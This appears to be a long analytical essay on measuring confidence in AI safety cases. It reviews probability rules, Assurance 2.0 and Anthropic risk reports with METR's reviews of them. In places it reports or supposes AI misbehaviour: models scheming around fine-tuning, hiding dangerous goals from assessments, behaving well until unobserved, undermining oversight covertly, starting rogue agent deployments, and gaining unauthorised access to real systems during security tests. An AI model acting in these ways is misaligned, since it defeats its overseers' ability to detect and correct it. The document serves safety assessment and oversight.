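*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both rules to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The claim is that if a new type of attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This claim has three subclaims, each with its own evidence and side-claim, and the numbers in the example are invented.

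| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the system offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A further side-claim, with confidence 0.8, is that no time passes between these stages. Multiplying all seven confidences gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0. This rule gives a lower bound on confidence whether or not the doubts are independent, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they say that it, like multiplication, assumes independence. The bound is exact when no two doubts can come true together.

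They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in this one claim, which requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, whichever rule the assessor uses. The rules give almost the same result here because, when every doubt is small, two will rarely prove correct at once. An argument with 100 components would need about 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable system.

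They tried using a panel of 50 simulated experts to get some figures. Each was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. As in the Delphi method for human experts, the copies gave probabilities, received a summary of the panel's answers, and answered again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities matched the frequency of events better than those from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The panel gave seven of eight possible defeaters to the safety case a probability of between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around its fine-tuning.

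Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. But Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that a method that always reports medium confidence would be repeatable too. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and the final average gives the most weight to the copies that changed their answers least. Success with questions about public events doesn't show that the panel can judge objections to a safety case.

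Barrett and colleagues use the numbers better when they compare doubts, which they call defeaters. One defeater is that new attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Under Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, refuting the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. A team with limited time could start with the first even if it did not trust the 0.17 estimate.

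### Why longer arguments score lower

Under either rule, the result depends only on the numbers that the assessor supplies, not on the shape of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby admitted in 2024 that removing a branch therefore raises confidence in the top claim. If Barrett and colleagues had left out the subclaim about taking the system offline, together with its evidence and side-claim, the product would have risen from 0.17 to 0.31. The shortened argument would fail at the logical layer, because detecting an attack doesn't take the system offline.

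By December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. They now thought that logic and probability treat subclaims differently. Logically, every subclaim in a step must be true. But a developer may include a second subclaim either to cover different circumstances or to support the same conclusion in a different way. When it supports the same conclusion, the extra evidence should raise confidence, but both rules lower it.

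In their new method, the formula depends on how the subclaims are related. The table shows the result of each formula for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using conditional confidences | 0.76 |
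| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the problem | Average with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | Largest confidence | 0.90 |
| Diverse: independent support for the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The results run from 0.55 to 0.997, and every one of them comes from additive probability.

### Cumulative and contained subclaims

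The cumulative formula is the definition of conditional probability, applied repeatedly. Bloomfield and Rushby use it to re-examine the cyber-misuse case. In that case, the claim that the safety case will be revised within five days already means within five days of detecting the attack, so the confidences are conditional and multiplying them is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8% because they leave out the side-claim about delays, and including it brings the figure back to 17%. The result is low because the inputs are low. Anyone who is only 48% confident that monitoring will work cannot be more than 48% confident in the whole sequence.

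The formula for contained subclaims is useful when an assessor might count the same evidence twice. In the example from the section on belief functions, a second team reanalysed the same 3,000 runs, and treating its 0.57 as independent support raised belief in the full claim to 0.82. The formula takes the larger of the two teams' figures, and since both are 0.57, belief stays at 0.57. Bloomfield and Rushby see little other use for it, except as a cautious fallback when nobody can show that two lines of evidence are independent.

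### Diverse subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate diverse support with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which should never run and can cause trouble if a fault activates it. Testing gives 95% confidence in this claim, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 0.05 and 0.10, gives 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are different enough, the result falls to just under 90%, lower than with testing alone.

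The formula can also count the prior twice, because Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence in a claim by its posterior probability, which already includes the prior. If the assessor was 90% confident before either check, static analysis that leaves the figure at 90% has added nothing, so the two checks together should give the 95% from testing. The formula still gives 99.5%. If the errors of the two checks are independent, Bayes's rule gives 97.7% for a prior of 80% and 99.4% for a prior of 50%. The formula is therefore about right for an assessor who starts out undecided, but its result is increasingly too high as the prior rises.

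Assurance 2.0 provides a partial safeguard by requiring assessors to first check how much each piece of evidence changes the probability of the claim. This check would exclude the worthless analysis, but it would not correct the figure in the 80% case.

### Partitioned subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate partitioned subclaims with a hypothetical system that has two hazards. They assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, including both together. If confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence that the list is complete gives 89.6%.

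If exactly one of these situations will arise, with those probabilities, the average gives the probability that the system will cope. But if the claim is that the system copes with all three, its probability cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures, so assigning it the average of 90.5% violates the rules of probability.

Suppose the assessor learns that the example model fails in 1 of every 50 tasks of the untested kinds. The full claim is then certainly false. An assessor who weights the two groups by their share of use would still calculate a confidence of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855. Giving the untested kinds more weight would lower this figure, but it would stay above zero unless they got all the weight.

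### Where Bayesian networks help

None of these formulas work when claims depend on each other in complicated ways. In those cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts influence which. The assessor gives probabilities for each fact, conditional on the facts that influence it, and software calculates the other probabilities.

Wrongly assuming that subclaims are independent can make a long chain of argument look too weak and a second line of evidence look too strong. Suppose two subclaims rely on the same automated grader, the only doubt about either is whether the grader works, and the assessor is 90% confident that it does. Each subclaim then has a confidence of 0.9. If the argument needs both, the correct confidence is also 0.9, because they hold or fail together, but the product rule gives 0.81. If either would be enough, the correct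 confidence is still 0.9, but the formula for diverse support gives 0.99.

Bloomfield and Rushby's own network concerns a program that has passed its tests. A faulty specification can mislead both the programmers and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct, so an incorrect program may pass. With their probabilities, an incorrect program passes about 14% of the time, or about 8% if the developer first confirms that the specification is easy to test against. They print 33% and 13%, but 33% cannot be right because an incorrect program passes at most 30% of the time in their table.

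They say that they made up the probabilities, and that the benefit is seeing which dependencies matter. Software cannot generate the network from the safety case, because the safety case does not include the dependencies. The work can also be extensive. One method that Graydon and Holloway reviewed needs twelve facts, nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for every step, and a full argument may have thousands of steps.

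### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They slightly changed each technique's own worked example and checked whether the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine of the techniques. For two others, they found no example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable.

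In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and good evidence shows that the developer has dealt with all of them. The technique rates the support for the safety claim at 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with strong evidence that the developer had not dealt with it. The rating fell only to 0.765, because the evidence for the other 20 hazards outweighed the change, so a reader who saw only the overall rating would have no reason to look further.

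How an analyst divides the hazards can also change the result. Suppose one subclaim has a confidence of 95% and another 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If the analyst splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Baconian counts also depend on how the hazards are divided.

In another technique, confidence in safety barely depends on confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When confidence in the list fell from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A fourth technique uses a questionnaire about who compiled the list and who checked it. Two incompetent engineers could get the highest score if they worked independently and someone had recorded their attendance at a workshop.

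Graydon and Holloway's main complaint is that the inventors had hardly tested whether their techniques work. They do not blame the underlying theories of probability. One team of inventors had compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but it used the same data to set the formulas and to check them. Another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinion, and 13 thought its technique would make assessments more accurate. Practitioners seem unconvinced. In a later study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

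### Do the replies succeed?

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of the counterexamples could not arise in Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate nothing until they have judged the argument sound. They would have rejected the claim about the badly supported hazard at this first layer. This is a good answer for a hopeless subclaim, but a weaker one for a subclaim that only just passes. If 19 subclaims have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.7, their average is 0.98, which doesn't reveal the weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to look at the numbers throughout the argument, which would reveal the 0.7, but then safety depends on that inspection rather than on the top figure.

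They call the example of the split subclaim contrived. They argue that if a developer divided one set of tests into ten, each part would give less confidence than the whole, and the overall figure would change only as much as it should. For the example model, however, the split would lower the overall figure even though the evidence is the same. Its 3,000 runs support the narrow claim with 95% confidence under a uniform prior, but 300 runs support it with only 26%. Replacing the 95% subclaim with ten batches at 26% would lower the average from 72.5% to 28%. The formula for diverse support does much better, combining the ten batches into 95% again.

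A better defence is that the weights were wrong. In Graydon and Holloway's example, the average rises from 72.5% to 90.9% because every subclaim gets equal weight. If the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the original one, the average stays at 72.5%. An assessor can avoid the rise by deciding how much each part of the argument matters before dividing it.

For the incomplete list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence for the listed hazards by the confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If these are 90% and 85%, confidence in safety is 76.5%. If the list is worthless, it drops almost to zero. This is more sensible than 86.4%, but it overcorrects, because a worthless list is a reason not to rely on the argument but doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

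Nobody has shown that the new method gives trustworthy figures either. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether different people get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether low scores predict accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples use invented numbers, so they show how the formulas work but not whether assessors would use the formulas well.

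### The case against belief functions

Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for belief functions in Assurance 2.0. They accept that such methods might help to weigh evidence, but point out that researchers still disagree about Dempster's rule and its many replacements. Their main criticism is that these methods are meant to assess an argument's logic, its strength and the objections to it all at once. In Assurance 2.0, assessors deal with counter-evidence before they calculate anything, so no disbelief remains to be combined.

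The last point is persuasive about conflict. The rules for combining belief functions differ mainly in how they treat conflicting evidence, and a developer should investigate an audit that contradicts the tests instead of averaging the two results. But ignorance can remain after the assessors have removed disbelief by answering every objection they can. The example model may still have an untested condition that they accept as a residual doubt, and a single probability does not distinguish this doubt from evidence of failure.

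The two approaches are also closer than Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. Their formula for diverse support is the one George Hooper used for independent witnesses, and Dempster's rule gives the same result when the evidence does not conflict. Hooper's figures were the chances that a witness is reliable, and they did not include a prior belief in what the witness reports. If we interpret the formula's inputs this way, it no longer counts the prior twice, but its result measures how well the evidence supports the claim rather than how probable the claim is.

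### When the argument fails but the claim is true

In the cyber-misuse case, the product of 0.17 is the probability that all seven components are true, so by additivity the probability that at least one is false is 0.83. The developer could still meet the seven-day limit if a component were false. For example, monitoring might take two days to detect an attack, longer than the argument assumes, and the system might still be offline by the fourth day. But the product rule treats 0.17 as the confidence that the developer would meet the limit, which leaves 0.83 as the confidence that it would not.

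Belief functions change only this last step. If the evidence gives each component the same support as before, with the rest left as ignorance, belief in the seven-day claim is also 0.17, disbelief is 0 and ignorance is 0.83. Belief is still low because the argument depends on seven things all being true. Only the Baconian rule avoids the decline, because it gives a combination the grade of its weakest part, but its grades are not probabilities.

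An additive assessor can keep the failure of the argument separate from the falsity of the claim by adding a term:

P(claim) = P(argument holds) + P(argument fails) × P(claim given that the argument fails).

Bloomfield and Rushby quote a similar formula for risk from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but do not use it in their rules for carrying confidence up the argument. For the example model, the argument holds with probability 0.57, so the full claim has a probability of 0.57 + 0.43*r*, where *r* is the chance that the claim is true even if the argument fails. If *r* is one half, the claim's probability is 0.785. If the assessor has no idea what *r* is, the probability can be anywhere from 0.57 to 1, which matches the belief and plausibility from the tests.

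*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) labels each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. If the justification for inferring a claim from its subclaims is true, the claim takes the value that its subclaims give it. If the justification is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain, whatever the values of its subclaims. In the paper's example, a program that finds cracks in photographs did as well as human experts on the same pictures, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person. The claim that the program matches an expert inspection is therefore uncertain.

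Hafver and colleagues label a claim true or false only when the evidence is strong. Strong evidence must come from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or be checked by such a source. If the example model's developer ran the tests and nobody independent checked them, even the narrow claim would be labeled uncertain. With an independent check, the narrow claim could be labeled true, but the full claim would still be uncertain because nobody has established that the results carry over.

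These labels treat missing evidence sensibly, but they don't show how much it matters. If one claim necessary to the argument is uncertain, the top claim is uncertain too, whether the necessary claim concerns a tenth of all tasks or one in a million. Hafver and colleagues note that an assessor could turn their rule into a probability by giving the claim a probability of one half whenever the justification fails. For the example model, that gives 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.77. They advise against this because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

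## How published risk reports describe the limits of their evidence

AI developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words instead of numbers. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates one risk "very low", two "very low but not negligible", and a fourth "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The fourth rating combines a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is with one about how good the evidence is. An outside reviewer agreed with the "very low" rating but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it, and no single grade or probability can express both of those judgements.

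### Two reports on sabotage

Anthropic (2025) published its first risk report in October 2025, as a trial run. It covers sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The company judged this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4. Its main reasons were that the model was unreliable on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

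The grade expresses only likelihood, but Anthropic described the strength of its evidence separately. It was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment and "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. It was not highly confident that its tests had brought out the model's full ability to conceal sabotage, and thought better prompting might noticeably improve the results. The evidence was more reassuring about harms that need long and careful execution than about harms from a single action.

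*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk of harm from sabotage as "very low". It gives no probability, because Anthropic did not think the ways such harm might arise were understood well enough for its staff to agree on a precise estimate. That is a good reason not to give a single number, but Anthropic could still have given a range. If staff estimates had run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for instance, publishing both figures would have shown readers roughly what "very low" meant. The document is called a "risk report" because "safety case" might have implied that it was arguing for a level of risk set in advance.

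Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reaches the same verdict. Anthropic argues that models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals, that its assessment of this model found no evidence of any, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. It does not consider any of these claims sufficient alone. The assessment's value as evidence depends on the last claim, since finding no dangerous goals means little if the model could have hidden them. Anthropic also claims that the model has limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans, which supports the case for the company's safeguards.

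Anthropic admits that its case is weaker for misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances, because that evidence depends on which situations it tested. It also says that it cannot definitively rule out deliberate interference with training. It claims that its training tasks are too narrow to encourage a model to seek power, but it has no crisp definition of narrowness. It therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for this concern, and no score was above 18. Anthropic discloses that it left out a small minority of environments on which the grader failed to run, so readers know that the maximum of 18 doesn't cover every environment. The scores also depend on the judgement of a closely related model.

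### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its support

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the first report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For each claim, it separately rated the information provided, the reasoning, and its own agreement. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 contributed very little to catastrophic risk, but found at least one significant issue with the information and one with the reasoning. It only "mostly" agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, partly because Anthropic had not made clear how complex a task had to be. It also wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

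METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. METR had used a similar checklist when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and its *Progress Report* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such answers can remove a doubt about the evidence without another test run, but the evaluator has to trust the developer.

In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about how well Anthropic's assessment could detect misalignment. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment might have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major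 incident.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research and development. The section covers the risk that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power, or to cause a catastrophe if the AI had dangerous goals. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the necessary work. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomy, so, as METR explains, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

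METR did not think the survey adequately supported the conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. In summarizing the results, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

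With so few people, one missing answer can matter. Suppose the other 15 were a random sample of a large staff and all said that the model could not do the work. The 95% upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes is then 17% if the missing answer was also a no, and 26% if it was a yes. An analyst who does not know the answer can report both figures, whereas counting it as a no treats missing information as evidence that the model is incapable.

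METR agreed with the report's "very low" rating but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

A single probability cannot represent this position. Suppose a reviewer gives the conclusion a probability of 0.6 on the report's evidence alone and 0.95 on everything known. Publishing only the 0.95 would hide the weakness of the report, while the 0.6 alone understates the reviewer's current confidence. A reviewer who uses additive probability can publish both figures and say what evidence each one uses. With belief functions, the reviewer could give the conclusion low belief and high plausibility on the report's evidence, and much higher belief on all the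 evidence. The distinction matters for the next model because the later, reassuring evidence was about Claude Opus 4.6 and may not carry over, whereas the survey's weaknesses will if the developer uses it again.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's grades have expressed different things at different times:

| Date | Risk | Grade | What the grade expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible | Likelihood |
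| February 2026 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Likelihood |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low | Likelihood |
| February 2026 | New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Likelihood and strength of evidence, separately |
| April 2026 | Misalignment, Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Likelihood, with a comparison |
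| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Likelihood and strength of evidence, combined |

The April grade's comparison is useful because "very low" alone would not have shown the increase. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but considered its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models.

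Grades with such similar names are easy to confuse. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card because it described alignment risk as "low" while the main text described it as "very low". METR's review of the first sabotage report also calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later. If each grade had a published range of probabilities, readers could at least tell how much the difference mattered.

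The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an internal-only model somewhat more capable than those it had released. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's individual claims implied that the risk was very low, but the company chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. Readers cannot tell from the word "low" alone whether Anthropic had found more signs of danger or become less sure of its evidence.

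Raising the grade makes sense even in purely additive terms, because uncertainty about a small risk can raise the overall probability. Suppose an assessor was sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, but now thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability rises to about 1 in 900, although 1 in 10,000 is still the most likely figure. A decision-maker should use the higher number, but someone deciding what research to do next also needs to know why it rose, since better tests might bring it down again.

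The August argument divides misalignment into types and estimates the expected harm from each as

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented.

The last factor is conditional on the misalignment having occurred. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that was widespread but unknown. thezvi disagrees, because unknown misalignment is misalignment the company has failed to detect, and it would probably then fail to prevent the harm. This seems right to me, although some safeguards, such as limits on what a model can access, do not require anyone to know that the model is misaligned.

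The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. An assessor who treated doubts about each claim as independent would therefore underestimate the chance that several fail together. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Since this risk is part of the total, the total could not have been "very low" anyway.

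Anthropic lists four limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some narrowly triggered misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are mostly undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt what the evidence shows. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect, so its estimate of how much evaluation awareness weakens its tests is uncertain too.

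A grade can also depend on safeguards that were not fully in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August edition, the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. It also reports that Anthropic lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

On automated research, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its own work significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two findings are compatible because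 the threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low.

### When finding nothing is evidence

In the August report, misalignment counts as "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it likely exists, and as "unknown" otherwise. thezvi objects that this groups things "you don't know about but that could exist" with things you have good reason to think do not exist. "Unknown" therefore covers both a fault that careful testing has almost ruled out and one that nobody has looked for. If Anthropic rates unknown misalignment as unlikely because nobody has seen it, the rating is justified only if someone would have seen it had it existed.

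Finding no fault in a model is evidence that it has none to the extent that the search would have found a fault if there were one. If the search would probably have missed the fault, finding nothing means little, just as passing a test means little if an unsafe model would pass it too.

In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic treats the good record of its earlier models as evidence about the new one because their training is similar, the earlier models are not dramatically less capable, and neither its staff nor outside researchers found significant warning signs despite looking hard. Anthropic says this reasoning cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It also accepts that a misaligned model might behave well for many months because it had decided it could not risk being caught, in which case its good behaviour "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment".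 Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for current models, because it would expect to have seen failures in less careful models first.

This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on whether Anthropic would notice those earlier failures. Some evidence on this came in July 2026, when the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. thezvi notes that the company had not noticed them until events at OpenAI prompted this review, and asks whether it would notice other kinds of misalignment.

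US Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that three cybersecurity incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access and then passing the remaining 9.2 million to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

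The second search is much better evidence than the first because it was much larger and could be checked against four known incidents. It caught all four, but that is a small test. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it broadened the search, so the search might be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

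The same lack of incidents can be strong evidence against one danger and weak evidence against another. If Claude Opus 4.6 had automated an entire field of research, somebody would probably have noticed and reported it, so the lack of such reports supported METR's conclusion. A few weeks without a major incident are much weaker evidence against the possibility that a model misbehaves rarely or is waiting for a better opportunity.

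### "Cannot rule out" as a reason to act

Saying that a danger cannot be ruled out means that its plausibility is too high to ignore, even if little or no evidence supports it. Developers sometimes add safeguards on this basis. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons made them necessary. It later took a similar approach to automated research, committing to write sabotage reports to a stricter standard for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what each model could do.

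The tests gave the claim that the example model exceeds the failure limit a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.43. A rule that triggered safeguards above 0.1 would therefore require them if it used plausibility but not if it used belief. A rule based on plausibility also gives the developer a reason to test the four neglected kinds of task, since clean results could lower the figure. Under a rule based on belief, the developer has nothing to gain from testing them and might find a failure.

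The drawback of "cannot rule out" is that nobody can rule out a risk completely. Anthropic could not definitively rule out interference with the training of Claude Opus 4.6, but still rated the overall risk very low. There the phrase described a residual doubt, whereas in the other case it was a reason to adopt the stricter protections. The phrase needs a threshold, such as a plausibility above 5%, because without one it could justify any safeguard or none.

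A short account of a precaution may also leave readers unsure what the developer found. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some development of Astra, an unreleased model. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in a headline that Astra had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, but the summary below it mentioned only that internal evaluations had found significant progress in agentic coding and cybersecurity. Significant progress could mean that the model had crossed the threshold, or only that OpenAI could no longer rule this out.

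A negative label can be ambiguous too. According to FutureSearch (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for machine-learning research as "CCL not reached". The label alone could mean either that tests showed the model was below the level or that they did not show it was above. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo concluded that its results were weak evidence either way. This is clearer because it describes the strength of the evidence without grading the risk.

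### What reviewers can publish

In a pilot assessment covering February and March 2026, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. The second conclusion needs stronger evidence than the first because it rules out a possibility rather than leaving one open. METR (2026) later said that its broad analysis and deep access to the companies let it put this upper limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

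METR is unusually open about what its report may leave out. A company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but the absence of a particular criticism doesn't show that METR found nothing to criticise.

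Similar caution applies to METR's October 2026 review of the August misalignment argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sums up the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked a hostile one, because readers might never have seen the hostile review. The power to veto does not weaken published criticism in this way. METR had much more access for its November review. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had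 done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

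## How a safety case can state what its evidence does not establish

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate. A developer can also separate its conclusions from the strength of its evidence in its own safety case. It can limit its claims to what the tests cover, state the assumptions behind any wider claim, list the remaining doubts, and say what would make it withdraw the claim. None of these methods requires a new kind of probability, but each has drawbacks.

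### Limiting the claim

The developer of the example model could assert the narrow claim instead of the full one. That protects users only if the developer also limits the deployment, since people will otherwise give the model the untested kinds of task. A time limit, a list of approved tools and a ban on working with other agents would exclude many of those tasks.

Such controls do not have to stop every untested task. Suppose they stop 90% of them, so that the rest make up about 1.1% of the deployment instead of 10%. If the model fails in 1 of every 3,000 tasks of the tested kinds, which is its average rate after the clean runs, it could fail in up to 1 in 16 of the remaining untested tasks and still meet the overall limit. Without the controls, it could fail in only about 1 in 140 untested tasks. The controls would have to stop about 99.4% of untested tasks for the model to meet the limit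 even if it failed in every one that got through.

Tasks where the model thinks nobody is watching are hard to exclude, because no filter can reliably detect what the model believes. The developer would have to define them by something observable, such as whether the prompt mentions monitoring. The developer could then enforce the exclusion, but it might not match the condition that caused the worry.

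### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. It lists three assumptions for an existing model: the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, a model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail the dangerous tasks they stand in for, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. Seven more concern forecasts about future models, for example that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. If a developer cannot justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think nobody should infer anything about the model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

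Barnett and Thiergart would also let regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate. This is much more demanding than publishing a list. They think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for models that act on their own, so a strict regulator might halt most frontier development regardless of test results. The rule would also give developers a reason to leave weak assumptions off the list, so reviewers would have to look for missing assumptions as well as bad justifications. METR's checklists, described in the previous section, are a milder version in which the developer confirms assumptions to an evaluator.

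For the example model, the list would include the assumptions behind the 95%, such as independent runs and a reliable grader. The full claim also depends on an assumption about the untested kinds of task. Listing that assumption separately shows readers that they can reject the full claim without questioning the test results.

### A separate argument about confidence

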